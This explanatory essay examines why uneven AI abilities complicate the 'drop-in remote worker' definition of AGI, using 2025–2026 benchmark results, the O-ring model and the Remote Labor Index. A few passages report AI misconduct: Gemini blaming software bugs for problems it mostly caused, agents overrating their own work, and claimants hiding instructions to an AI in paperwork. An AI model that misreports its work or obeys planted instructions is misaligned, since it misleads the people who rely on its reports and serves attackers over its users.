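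AI products hide this weakness fairly well. A model can take in a lot of text at once, so the software around it can paste in earlier conversations or a whole codebase before each new request. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Another workaround hides a model's tendency to invent facts by looking them up in a database. It is less clear whether an employer should care, since people keep notes too. Relying on notes is a problem only if they work worse than memory would, and for long jobs they probably did in 2025.

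Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and replaces the ordinary average with averages that penalize uneven scores. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single score near zero drags down the result. GPT-5's working memory scores were 100 for text, 50 for combining different kinds of input, 25 for images and 0 for sound. Their ordinary average is 43.8, and their geometric mean is 1.9. (The calculation presumably replaces the 0 with a tiny number, since the geometric mean would otherwise be exactly zero.) The lower figure is more accurate for a job that needs all four kinds of memory, but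 far too low for a claims analyst who works only with text.

The choice of domains also affects the total score. The older form of the theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately, so memory makes up a fifth of the score, and both models did badly on it.

The total score doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the profile became slightly less even, with the standard deviation of the ten scores rising from 2.7 points to 3.1. Memory storage accounts for the rise. Without that domain, the spread hardly changes, from 2.7 to 2.6. These figures are not comparable with J, since they are based on tasks passed rather than distances from the human average, but they point in the opposite direction from the Gemini example. The shape of the profile also changed. GPT-4 was better at writing than at mathematics, and GPT-5 had full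 marks in both.

Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on the project's website, so people who quote 57% as the state of AI are describing a model from August 2025. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) has newer profiles of several AI systems, covering eight dimensions of ability that differ from the project's. The two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but the systems' profiles had much the same shape. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. If systems from different developers have the same weaknesses, the cause is probably something in how the whole industry builds them.

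### How far the gaps moved in 2026

The newest systems' scores on some tests show how fast a gap can appear and close. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). The two figures come from different problem sets. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale could explain only part of a rise of more than 90 points.

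Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that people find much easier, show jaggedness very clearly. The test consists of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026), as revised in April, gave 0.50% as the best score of any leading AI model.

It did not last long. On July 24 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, as ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5*. On September 3 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Within about six months, the best score had gone from almost nothing to well over half. Astra was still uneven by this measure, since it had nearly exhausted a set of problems that defeat most mathematicians and was losing more than a third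 of the points on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. (A percentage on one test doesn't mean the same as a percentage on another, so the size of that difference shouldn't be taken too literally.)

ARC Prize obtained Astra's 62.7% score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The change of harness added 37 points, which is more than the gap of about 32 points between the standard scores of Astra and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

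Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone comparing two models should hold everything else constant and use the lower figure. An employer gets the harness too, so the higher figure arguably describes the worker, provided that the harness helps as much with ordinary work as with these puzzles. The result also suggests that a good part of Astra's difficulty was in retaining what it had learned during a long session. That would fit with the memory weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in earlier models, though the two scores alone can't prove it.

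It is hard to tell from benchmarks alone whether the unevenness is shrinking. The gap between AI and people on any fixed test tends to close, but test designers look for things that people can do and AI can't, so the newest test will usually show a large gap, whether or not such gaps are becoming rarer. In the Gemini example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test, well below the human average. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it, which by the same formula is about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average. That same month, it scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize test that had exposed a larger gap.

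### Why the unevenness might last

Toner thinks AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. Her examples come from 2024 and 2025. Models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. In a contest between AI models to sell merchandise online, Google's Gemini attributed problems to software bugs when it had mostly caused them by clicking in the wrong place. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, Claude did little to pursue an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Some of these failures have probably gone by now, but Toner also gives four reasons to expect new ones.

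AI abilities are uneven partly because success is easier to check in some tasks than in others. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. They can't do this for business strategy, because the results take years to appear and have many causes. Toner gives the everyday example of planning a summer of camps for several children whose friends are going to different camps. The task doesn't require great intellect, but it would be hard to write down what counts as a good answer. Karpathy gives the same explanation for the unevenness, and Morris and colleagues also suggest that training on checkable answers may make models more uneven.

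The scores from 2026 fit this explanation well. Mathematics has answers that a computer can check, and models improved enormously at it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count against Toner either, because its environments have a definite goal, so a computer can score each attempt and a developer can train on similar games. The closing of that gap in six months is therefore little evidence about whether the gap in business strategy will close. But checkability can't explain everything. In 2023, GPT-4 was still poor at mathematics but already good at marketing copy and product ideas, even though no computer can check whether a press release is good. It had learned to write from an enormous amount of human writing. So models can do well where there is either a lot of human work to imitate or a reliable way to score their own work, and they are most likely to struggle where both are scarce.

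Toner's next reason is context, the background a worker needs to do the job. A programmer's context is mostly code, which the programmer can paste straight into a model, but much of what Toner's colleague in university finance needs to know has never been written down. Longer inputs and better harnesses have surely helped with the written part, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much it can matter how a system handles context. But the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, and no test described here measures how well a system finds out what only its colleagues know.

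Written context isn't always enough, either. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 had access to the interview notes, which contained the decisive details, but it failed to connect them with the spreadsheet. That is a weakness in reasoning, the area where GPT-5 improved most.

Her third reason is that some settings contain opponents. A scientist who uses AI for research can assume that nobody is trying to make it fail, but an insurer has to deal with claimants who lie, and a clever one might hide instructions to the AI in the paperwork. Toner thinks that models are getting harder to fool in this way but that the danger will hold back AI much more in some industries than in others. Average scores are a poor guide to this danger because if an AI system resists 99 tricks out of 100, people who want to cheat it will share the one that works, and it will work on every copy of the system. FrontierMath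 and ARC-AGI-3 involve no opponents, so even a perfect score on both wouldn't show whether a system can resist being tricked.

The last reason is physical work. It matters much less for the remote-worker definition, except where a remote job depends on hands-on experience.

### Why it might not

The more modest form of the opposing view is that ordinary progress will fill the gaps one by one. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through the domains in which GPT-5 lost points and consider what it would take to fix each. (Khoja also co-wrote the ten-domain test.) They sort possible advances into routine engineering, breakthroughs about as large as the first reasoning models, and rare changes that remake the field.

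They expect routine engineering to be enough for nearly everything. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of spatial navigation, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. They suspect that the remaining trouble with visual puzzles comes from perception rather than reasoning. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a picture-based IQ test when someone described the pictures in words. One engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC puzzles when he enlarged the grids, although the logic was the same.

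Khoja and Hiscott were right about visual puzzles, at least about the direction of progress. They wrote in October 2025 that models remained below people on the ARC tests, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was well above the human average on the first of them. They were less confident about progress in understanding the physical world, where the best models did little better than chance at judging whether a video showed something physically possible. They thought engineering would not be enough for long-term memory. A model's knowledge is fixed when training ends, and they expected that changing this would take a breakthrough, though only a medium-sized one.

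Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The threshold is well chosen in one respect, because a system with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, however strong it is elsewhere. But the forecast is about Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, and they say their score doesn't predict whether AI can automate jobs. None of the domains covers dealing with opponents, handling office politics or judging a strategy that takes years to pay off, so Khoja and Hiscott could be right about all ten domains even if Toner is right about jobs.

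On another version of the modest view, AI will stay uneven but the unevenness won't matter. One Useful Thing attributes this idea to Tomas Pueyo, who drew human ability as a shape that hardly changes and AI ability as a jagged shape that grows until it covers the human one completely. AI would still be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but better than any person at both.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks jaggedness alone makes AGI impossible, but it assumes that every part of the shape is growing. Mollick doubts this because of memory, and the ten-domain scores give him some support, since three of them didn't change between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He thinks AI could become extraordinarily capable without ever quite covering everything people do.

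Mollick also describes how gaps close, which gives the other side some support. AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their products back, so a weakness can persist for years and then disappear quickly. This happened with mathematics and with presentation slides. Models could summarise a book long before they could lay out an attractive slide, but slides improved almost at once when Google released a much better image generator in late 2025. The fact that a gap has lasted a long time is therefore weak evidence that it will last much longer, and the zero score for memory might change with a single release. In Mollick's experience, however, each such jump has so far left other work that AI still does badly.

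Aschenbrenner takes the bolder view that automated AI researchers would quickly overcome any remaining obstacles. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might remove its own weaknesses this way.

The fast progress in 2026 makes the idea more plausible but doesn't test it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 might have risen quickly because AI systems helped with the research, or because several companies with large budgets had a clear target. Morris and colleagues also point out that an uneven system can speed up research substantially without being able to do all of it. Much of AI research is engineering, so a system that excels at code would remove one of the main delays, even if people still had to supply most of the ideas.

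To improve a model at a task, even a faster researcher has to be able to tell which of two versions is better at it. This takes minutes for mathematics. For looking after the same suppliers over several years, or deciding which disputed claims to fight in court, it may take as long as the task itself, unless someone finds a quicker test that predicts the result. An AI researcher might well be good at finding such tests. Until it finds them, automated research would probably make the fastest progress on the abilities that are already easiest to measure, and AI abilities could become more uneven before they become less so.

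## Why does an uneven system make the test hard to pass and hard to read?

If AI abilities stay uneven, the remote-worker test will be harder to apply than it sounds, because the usual ways of judging a worker assume the human pattern of abilities. A manager hiring a claims analyst sees only a degree, an interview and perhaps one practice case, and expects the rest of the analyst's work to be about as good.

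### Judging a worker from a sample

This usually works with people. When psychologists give a large group many different mental tests, the scores on almost every pair of tests correlate positively. For instance, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at number puzzles. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists now call it the positive manifold. The correlations are far from perfect but still useful. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one will score, on average, one standard deviation above the mean on the other.

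Interviewers also assume applicants have abilities so ordinary that nobody tests them. An applicant who can explain a difficult exclusion clause will almost certainly remember the next day what the manager said.

AI systems can violate both expectations. With a correlation of 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would have predicted a visual-puzzle score one standard deviation above the human average, but its actual score was one standard deviation below. The models that struggled with Toner's crossing lines could answer PhD-level science questions. Her three-year-old will probably manage the lines within a year but is far from being able to answer those questions.

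The positive manifold describes people, who have similar brains and mostly learn in similar ways. An AI system's abilities depend much more on what its developer trained it to do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, cites Beren Millidge's observation that developers spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and model answers for the abilities that benchmarks measure. A high score may mainly show that the developer bought a lot of similar material. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

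Newer AI models tend to beat older ones at most tasks, so AI scores do rise together in that sense. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains Hendrycks and colleagues tested. This helps an employer choose between two models, but it doesn't show that the better one reaches the human level at an untested task. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI system's best work may overestimate its weaker abilities and so trust it too much.

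However, an employer may be able to test an AI system directly on the job's tasks instead of inferring how it will perform. An insurer can run the system on 10,000 old claims before it handles a live one, far more than it could ask of a human applicant. Every copy of the model has the same abilities, so one thorough test covers all of them. Patel similarly argues that good applicants are hard to identify and bad hires are expensive, but a company that has vetted one AI worker can run more copies of it.

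This is a good reply for work that leaves records, but a weaker one for work that the old files don't contain, such as calming an angry policyholder or noticing a new kind of fraud. One reader of Patel's essay pointed out that calculus students make common, predictable mistakes, while AI systems' mistakes are hard to anticipate. Testers who don't know where to look for mistakes have to check nearly everything in the job.

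### One failure in twenty tasks

The more tasks a job contains, the more chances an AI system has to fail at one. Suppose every job consists of 20 necessary tasks, a system can do a share p of all tasks, and its failures are spread randomly across them. The chance that it can do all 20 tasks in a given job is then p²⁰.

| Share of tasks the system can do | Jobs with no gaps | Jobs with at most one gap | Jobs with at most two gaps |
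|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 39% | 68% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |

A system that can do 95% of all tasks can therefore do only about a third of jobs completely. It would need to do 96.6% of tasks to cover half of all jobs, and 99.5% to cover 90% of them. If the definition requires 99% of remote jobs, the system can fail at only about one task in 2,000.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures fall at random. Suppose there are 100 jobs with 20 tasks each, and a system fails at 100 of the 2,000 tasks. If all the failures are in five jobs, it can do the other 95. If each job contains one failure, it can't do any of them. The system does 95% of tasks either way, so its task score is a poor guide to how many jobs it can do unless one also knows how the failures are spread across jobs.

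Real failures surely cluster to some extent. A system that is bad at negotiating will fail at several tasks in a sales job and perhaps none in bookkeeping, so it can cover more jobs than it would if its failures were random. But a weakness that affects one task in nearly every job would leave it covering fewer.

The last two columns of the table show why the calculation is also too harsh. People are uneven too, and managers deal with it by dividing the work. If one analyst writes badly and another is bad with spreadsheets, they can swap tasks. If the system can do 95% of tasks, letting a colleague take over one task per job raises the share of jobs it can fill from 36% to 74%. A manager might also drop a task, such as a weekly report that nobody reads.

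Swapping tasks is harder when the workers are copies of one model, because they all have the same gaps. An insurer staffed only by 100 copies has nobody to take a task that the copies can't do. Using several models would help if they had different weaknesses, but the eight-dimension profiles described earlier had much the same shape across developers. In practice, most of the leftover tasks would go to people. A manager might move one of a new hire's tasks to a colleague, but wouldn't reorganise a whole department around an ability that every new hire lacked.

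### When one bad part spoils the product

Economists have a model of work in which a failure at one task reduces the value of all the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the part that malfunctioned in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because of one. In his model, a worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or always doing slightly imperfect work that costs 5% of its value. With n tasks and capital k, expected output is

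E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone does everything perfectly, and α measures how much capital contributes. Because the skills multiply, 20 tasks at 0.95 preserve only 36% of the product's value. The arithmetic is the same as for p²⁰, but it describes how well workers do their tasks, not how many they can do at all. Quantity can't make up for quality either. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

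Mistakes matter less if someone catches them in time. Kremer also considers work done in stages. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A human could check an AI system's work in the same way. How much checking this takes depends on the order of the work.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, with a person checking only the finished report. Adding a step to the chain makes the report more likely to be wrong but requires no extra check. A company may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid interrupting the chain.

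Suppose AI can do 16 of the 20 steps in a job. If the four it can't do come last, it can run the first 16 as one chain, and a person needs to check its work once. If they are steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, there are four short chains and four checks. Demirer and colleagues found that, in practice, AI did neighbouring steps more often than chance would predict, and did fewer steps in workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered. For most occupations they had to use a language model to work out the order of the tasks, but they found similar patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

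Checking an AI's work can also take more time than the AI saves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who gave it entire tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the results. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people who handed over whole tasks tended to know less about the work. The results also reflect the AI systems of 2025. Still, if an employer has to pay someone to read everything the AI worker produces, it is not equivalent to an ordinary employee.

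### Why jobs and wages are a poor guide

Watching the labour market may not be a reliable substitute for these calculations. Under the O-ring model, remote workers' wages or numbers might rise before they fall, even if AI systems are close to replacing those workers.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can devote more care to strategy. The remaining tasks now limit the quality of the service, so the lawyer may be worth more to the firm than before.

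Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out a simple version of the model. A worker has h hours and n tasks, and the quality of each task is a constant a times the hours spent on it. Dividing the time evenly gives every task a quality of ah/n. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spread all h hours over the other n − k. Output rises if

θ / (ah/n) > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

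The left side is the machine's quality relative to the worker's original quality. When a machine replaces the worker on 10 of 20 tasks, the right side is 0.5, so output rises if the machine is more than half as good as the worker was at those tasks. When it replaces the worker on 18, it must be at least 77% as good.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. In this version, quality grows in proportion to the time spent on a task, without limit. If a machine takes over just one of the 20 tasks and does it as well as the worker did, output rises to 2.65 times its previous level. Hardly any job works like that. For example, a letter to a policyholder doesn't become twice as good when an analyst spends twice as long on it.

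Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its workers, either. Imas imagines ten people who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the company needs only one of the ten workers. If lower prices attract enough new customers, it might hire more people. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), automating a narrow set of tasks can also reduce or even reverse the fall in demand for an occupation's workers, because they move their time to other tasks.

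The effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks AI automates. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that automating an occupation's simpler tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, which raises wages, while automating its hardest tasks makes the job easier to enter. Wages and employment can then move in opposite directions, and neither measures how much of the job AI can do.

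The change could also be sudden. Automating one of an analyst's 20 tasks saves the employer part of the analyst's time, but automating the last remaining task saves the entire salary. Companies therefore have the most to gain when a job is almost fully automated. A reader of Imas's article concluded that workers in such jobs could become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost that value. So the labour market could look healthy whether AI can do half of a job or nearly all of it.

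### Waiting for the weakest ability

An AI system can't pass a test that requires every necessary ability until the last of those abilities is good enough. Suppose a claims analyst needs 20 abilities. The system's levels in these abilities are spread evenly from three standard deviations below the typical analyst to three above, and all of them improve by one standard deviation a year. The system will take three years to match the analyst in its weakest ability. By then its average ability will be three standard deviations above the analyst's, and its best will be six above.

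In this example, the system never resembles an ordinary analyst. At first it does brilliant work but can't be trusted to handle a file unsupervised. By the time it passes a test based on the median human, it is better than nearly everyone in the office at nearly everything.

Coey (2026) concludes in *On Jaggedness* that judging AI by its worst performance only looks cautious. If abilities are very uneven, the worst one is a lagging indicator, so anyone who waits for it to improve will notice the change late. How much the worst ability matters also depends on the work. A researcher looking for a proof needs only one success, since a wrong proof is easy to throw away, but a chatbot that talks to millions of people can do terrible harm with one failure.

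AI can therefore have large effects on work long before any system qualifies as AGI. One Useful Thing describes a study of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. With GPT-4.1, researchers reproduced and updated 12 reviews in two days, work they estimated would take about 12 work-years by the usual methods. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so a person who knew the field had to deal with those cases. Although the AI saved nearly all of the labour, it fails under the remote-worker definition because a reviewer has to be able to send an email.

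Toner doubts the usefulness of the drop-in worker for this reason. She accepts that something like it may exist one day, but asks whether everything else will already have been transformed by then. She expects organisations that change their processes to suit AI to have the advantage until it arrives, and thinks teams of people and AI systems may remain important for a long time.

Morris and colleagues also think that a very uneven system could transform society before AI reaches a general human level. But they think a system with almost no memory or ability to plan would probably have little effect, however good it was at mathematics. They suggest that uneven systems may mostly complement people, whereas a more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people and then replace them quickly. They have not tested this hypothesis.

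A defender of the definition can reply that it was meant to answer a narrower question, whether employers still need people for remote work, and not to give early warning. Employers do need people until AI gains the last necessary ability. A claims department in which AI does 95% of the work still has to recruit people, pay them and listen when they threaten to leave, until AI can do the other 5%. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the definition for this purpose.

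Even then, AI may replace workers before it passes the test. Coey points out that companies will have a strong incentive to reorganise messy jobs so that AI can do the parts it is good at. An insurer that has done this may stop needing analysts while AI still can't do the analyst's original job.

### Learning on the job

The random-failure calculation is most misleading when a system lacks an ability that every job requires. If one task in each job depends on remembering what happened last month, a system without lasting memory could do 95% of all tasks and still be unable to fill any job.

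Steady reliability is one such requirement. Suppose handling a claim takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time. It will get 82% of claims entirely right, which is probably not good enough. If it catches every error and has an independent 99% chance of correcting each one, the figure rises to 99.8%. But a system that misreads a form once may well misread it again on a second attempt. People also make mistakes, so the system's error rate should be compared with that of the analysts who do the job now.

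Critics discuss continual learning, or learning from experience, more than any other ability. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) argues partly from his own experience. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short, language-only tasks, and he rated the models' work five out of ten. It bothered him more that the models didn't improve. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked, but a model that had picked up his preferences during a session lost them when the session ended.

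He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became. He thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from their failures and build up context. Unless AI improved at this, he expected it to eliminate less than 25% of white-collar employment, even if developers collected more data on each task. By contrast, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that existing methods and enough data could automate such jobs within five years, even if AI progress stalled.

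In his December essay, Patel explains why he thinks data on each task won't be enough. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that every lab prepares its slides differently and that every job is full of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training programme for each one wouldn't be worthwhile, and people don't need one to do these tasks.

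Developers can supply some of what is missing in several ways. The simplest is to let a system keep notes and read them before it continues. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises long sessions in this way, but Patel found that it sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A developer can also retrain the model on a customer's corrections. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's first essay, thought that this would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

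Greenblatt disagreed that training by reward is fundamentally different from how people learn. He thought people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but these were differences of degree, and both gaps were shrinking. He also thought that in most useful work something other than learning was holding AI back. For instance, AI systems in mid-2025 couldn't program as well as a person who had three hours, which is hardly enough time to learn a job.

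Patel doesn't think the problem is permanent. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December he predicted that developers would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to the June essay and gave even odds for the end of 2028, arguing that automated programming would speed up the research.

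Patel finds it implausible that AIs doing research without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give themselves that ability. According to a reply to the December essay, they would only have to speed up ordinary research enough to do 5 to 15 years of work in 1 to 3.

The same reply suggests that AI systems might not need to learn as efficiently as people. If a company runs tens of thousands of copies, the copies can gather experience in parallel, and the developer can train the next version on all of it. The AI might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn each skill and still learn it sooner. That could work well for claims analysis, because thousands of people do nearly the same job. It would help much less with the job of Toner's colleague in university finance, whose portals and contacts exist in only one place.

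## How do AI systems score on real remote work?

The most direct way to find out whether AI can do remote work is to give it some and have people judge the results. Several organisations now do this, and their scores differ widely. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three such tests, on which the best scores were then 4%, 30% and 74%. All three consist of professional work on a computer, so much of the difference must come from which tasks each test includes and how graders judge them.

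### Freelance projects as a test

The 4% score came from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the test with Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data. The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, a website where companies find people for short jobs, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They received 550 projects, discarded those with incomplete instructions or files that judges couldn't open, and added a few from elsewhere, which left 240.

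The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, architecture, game development, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, but a few took hundreds, which raises the average to 28.9. The median price was $200, and the whole set is worth about $144,000.

Each project has a brief, a folder of files from the client, and the freelancer's finished work. The AI agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three trained judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Small flaws are allowed in the AI's work if the freelancer's has them too. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

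The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged accurately. They rejected nearly all the AI work when the index came out, and two judges who each rejected a random 97% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' later checks are better evidence. They looked again at every piece of AI work that the judges had accepted. Two of the researchers also re-judged a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no case where the judges had wrongly preferred the freelancer.

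### One apartment, from brief to verdict

One of the ten public projects is the interior design of an apartment. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The brief asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic views and a sheet of materials, and for six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, although the floor plan was metric. For the best layout, the client also wanted plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The freelancer also had to provide a clean digital tracing of the original plan and the 3D files used to make the views, and reported spending 22 hours on the project.

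In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* showed three newer models' attempts at the bathroom project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was an unusable, misshapen block without surface textures. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. Fable 5's were the best of the three, but the verdict was still that no client would accept them as finished work.

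A project like this has many parts that must agree, so it resembles the jobs in the O-ring model, where one bad part spoils the product. Fable 5 came closer on a simpler project, in which a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone changed to a marquise cut. Its ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude up close, and the project failed too.

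### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the complaints from about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple interactive charts.

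The six projects that Manus completed were also cheap, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Manus's score would have been half as high if the index had weighted projects by dollar value.

| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Cowork | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
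| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, but the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI both list 15.8%.

With so few successes, small differences between systems mean very little. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, but Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is much harder to explain by luck.

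Scores have risen since October 2025 partly because the testing method changed. At launch, sessions on the computer-use harness ended after an hour by default. No agent spent more than $30 on a project, and the average was $2.34. Brand and Burnham add that the computers lacked much of the software the work required, so they suspect the first scores were too low. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The models worked in Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses, with an added tool for operating a screen and mouse. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

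The Center also added a critic, a second agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes, as a client does for a human freelancer. It added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the rise these changes explain, because Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public ranking, has no score for an older model under the July arrangements. Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the launch models but completed only nine projects, so those two changes can't have raised the score much by themselves. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked in the same harness, yet Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them, so most of that increase is probably due to the model. It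 is harder to separate the model's effect from that of the other changes in the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 is still the newest model in Scale AI's ranking, which doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Scores were rising fast in the summer, so the best AI available may well score above 15.8% by now.

### What a success costs

If a drop-in worker has to make sense at its price, as Daniel Reeves thinks, the July budgets matter. Fable 5's limit of $150 per project is three-quarters of the median human price. If it had spent the full amount on all 240 projects, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The actual cost per success must be lower because most projects stayed under the limit, and a sensible client would reduce it further by not giving AI projects it was almost certain to fail.

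Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings that they call autoflation. For each project, it takes the cheapest way of getting acceptable work, whether from the freelancer or from any of the AI agents, and compares the total with what the freelancers charged:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest AI success) / Σ human cost

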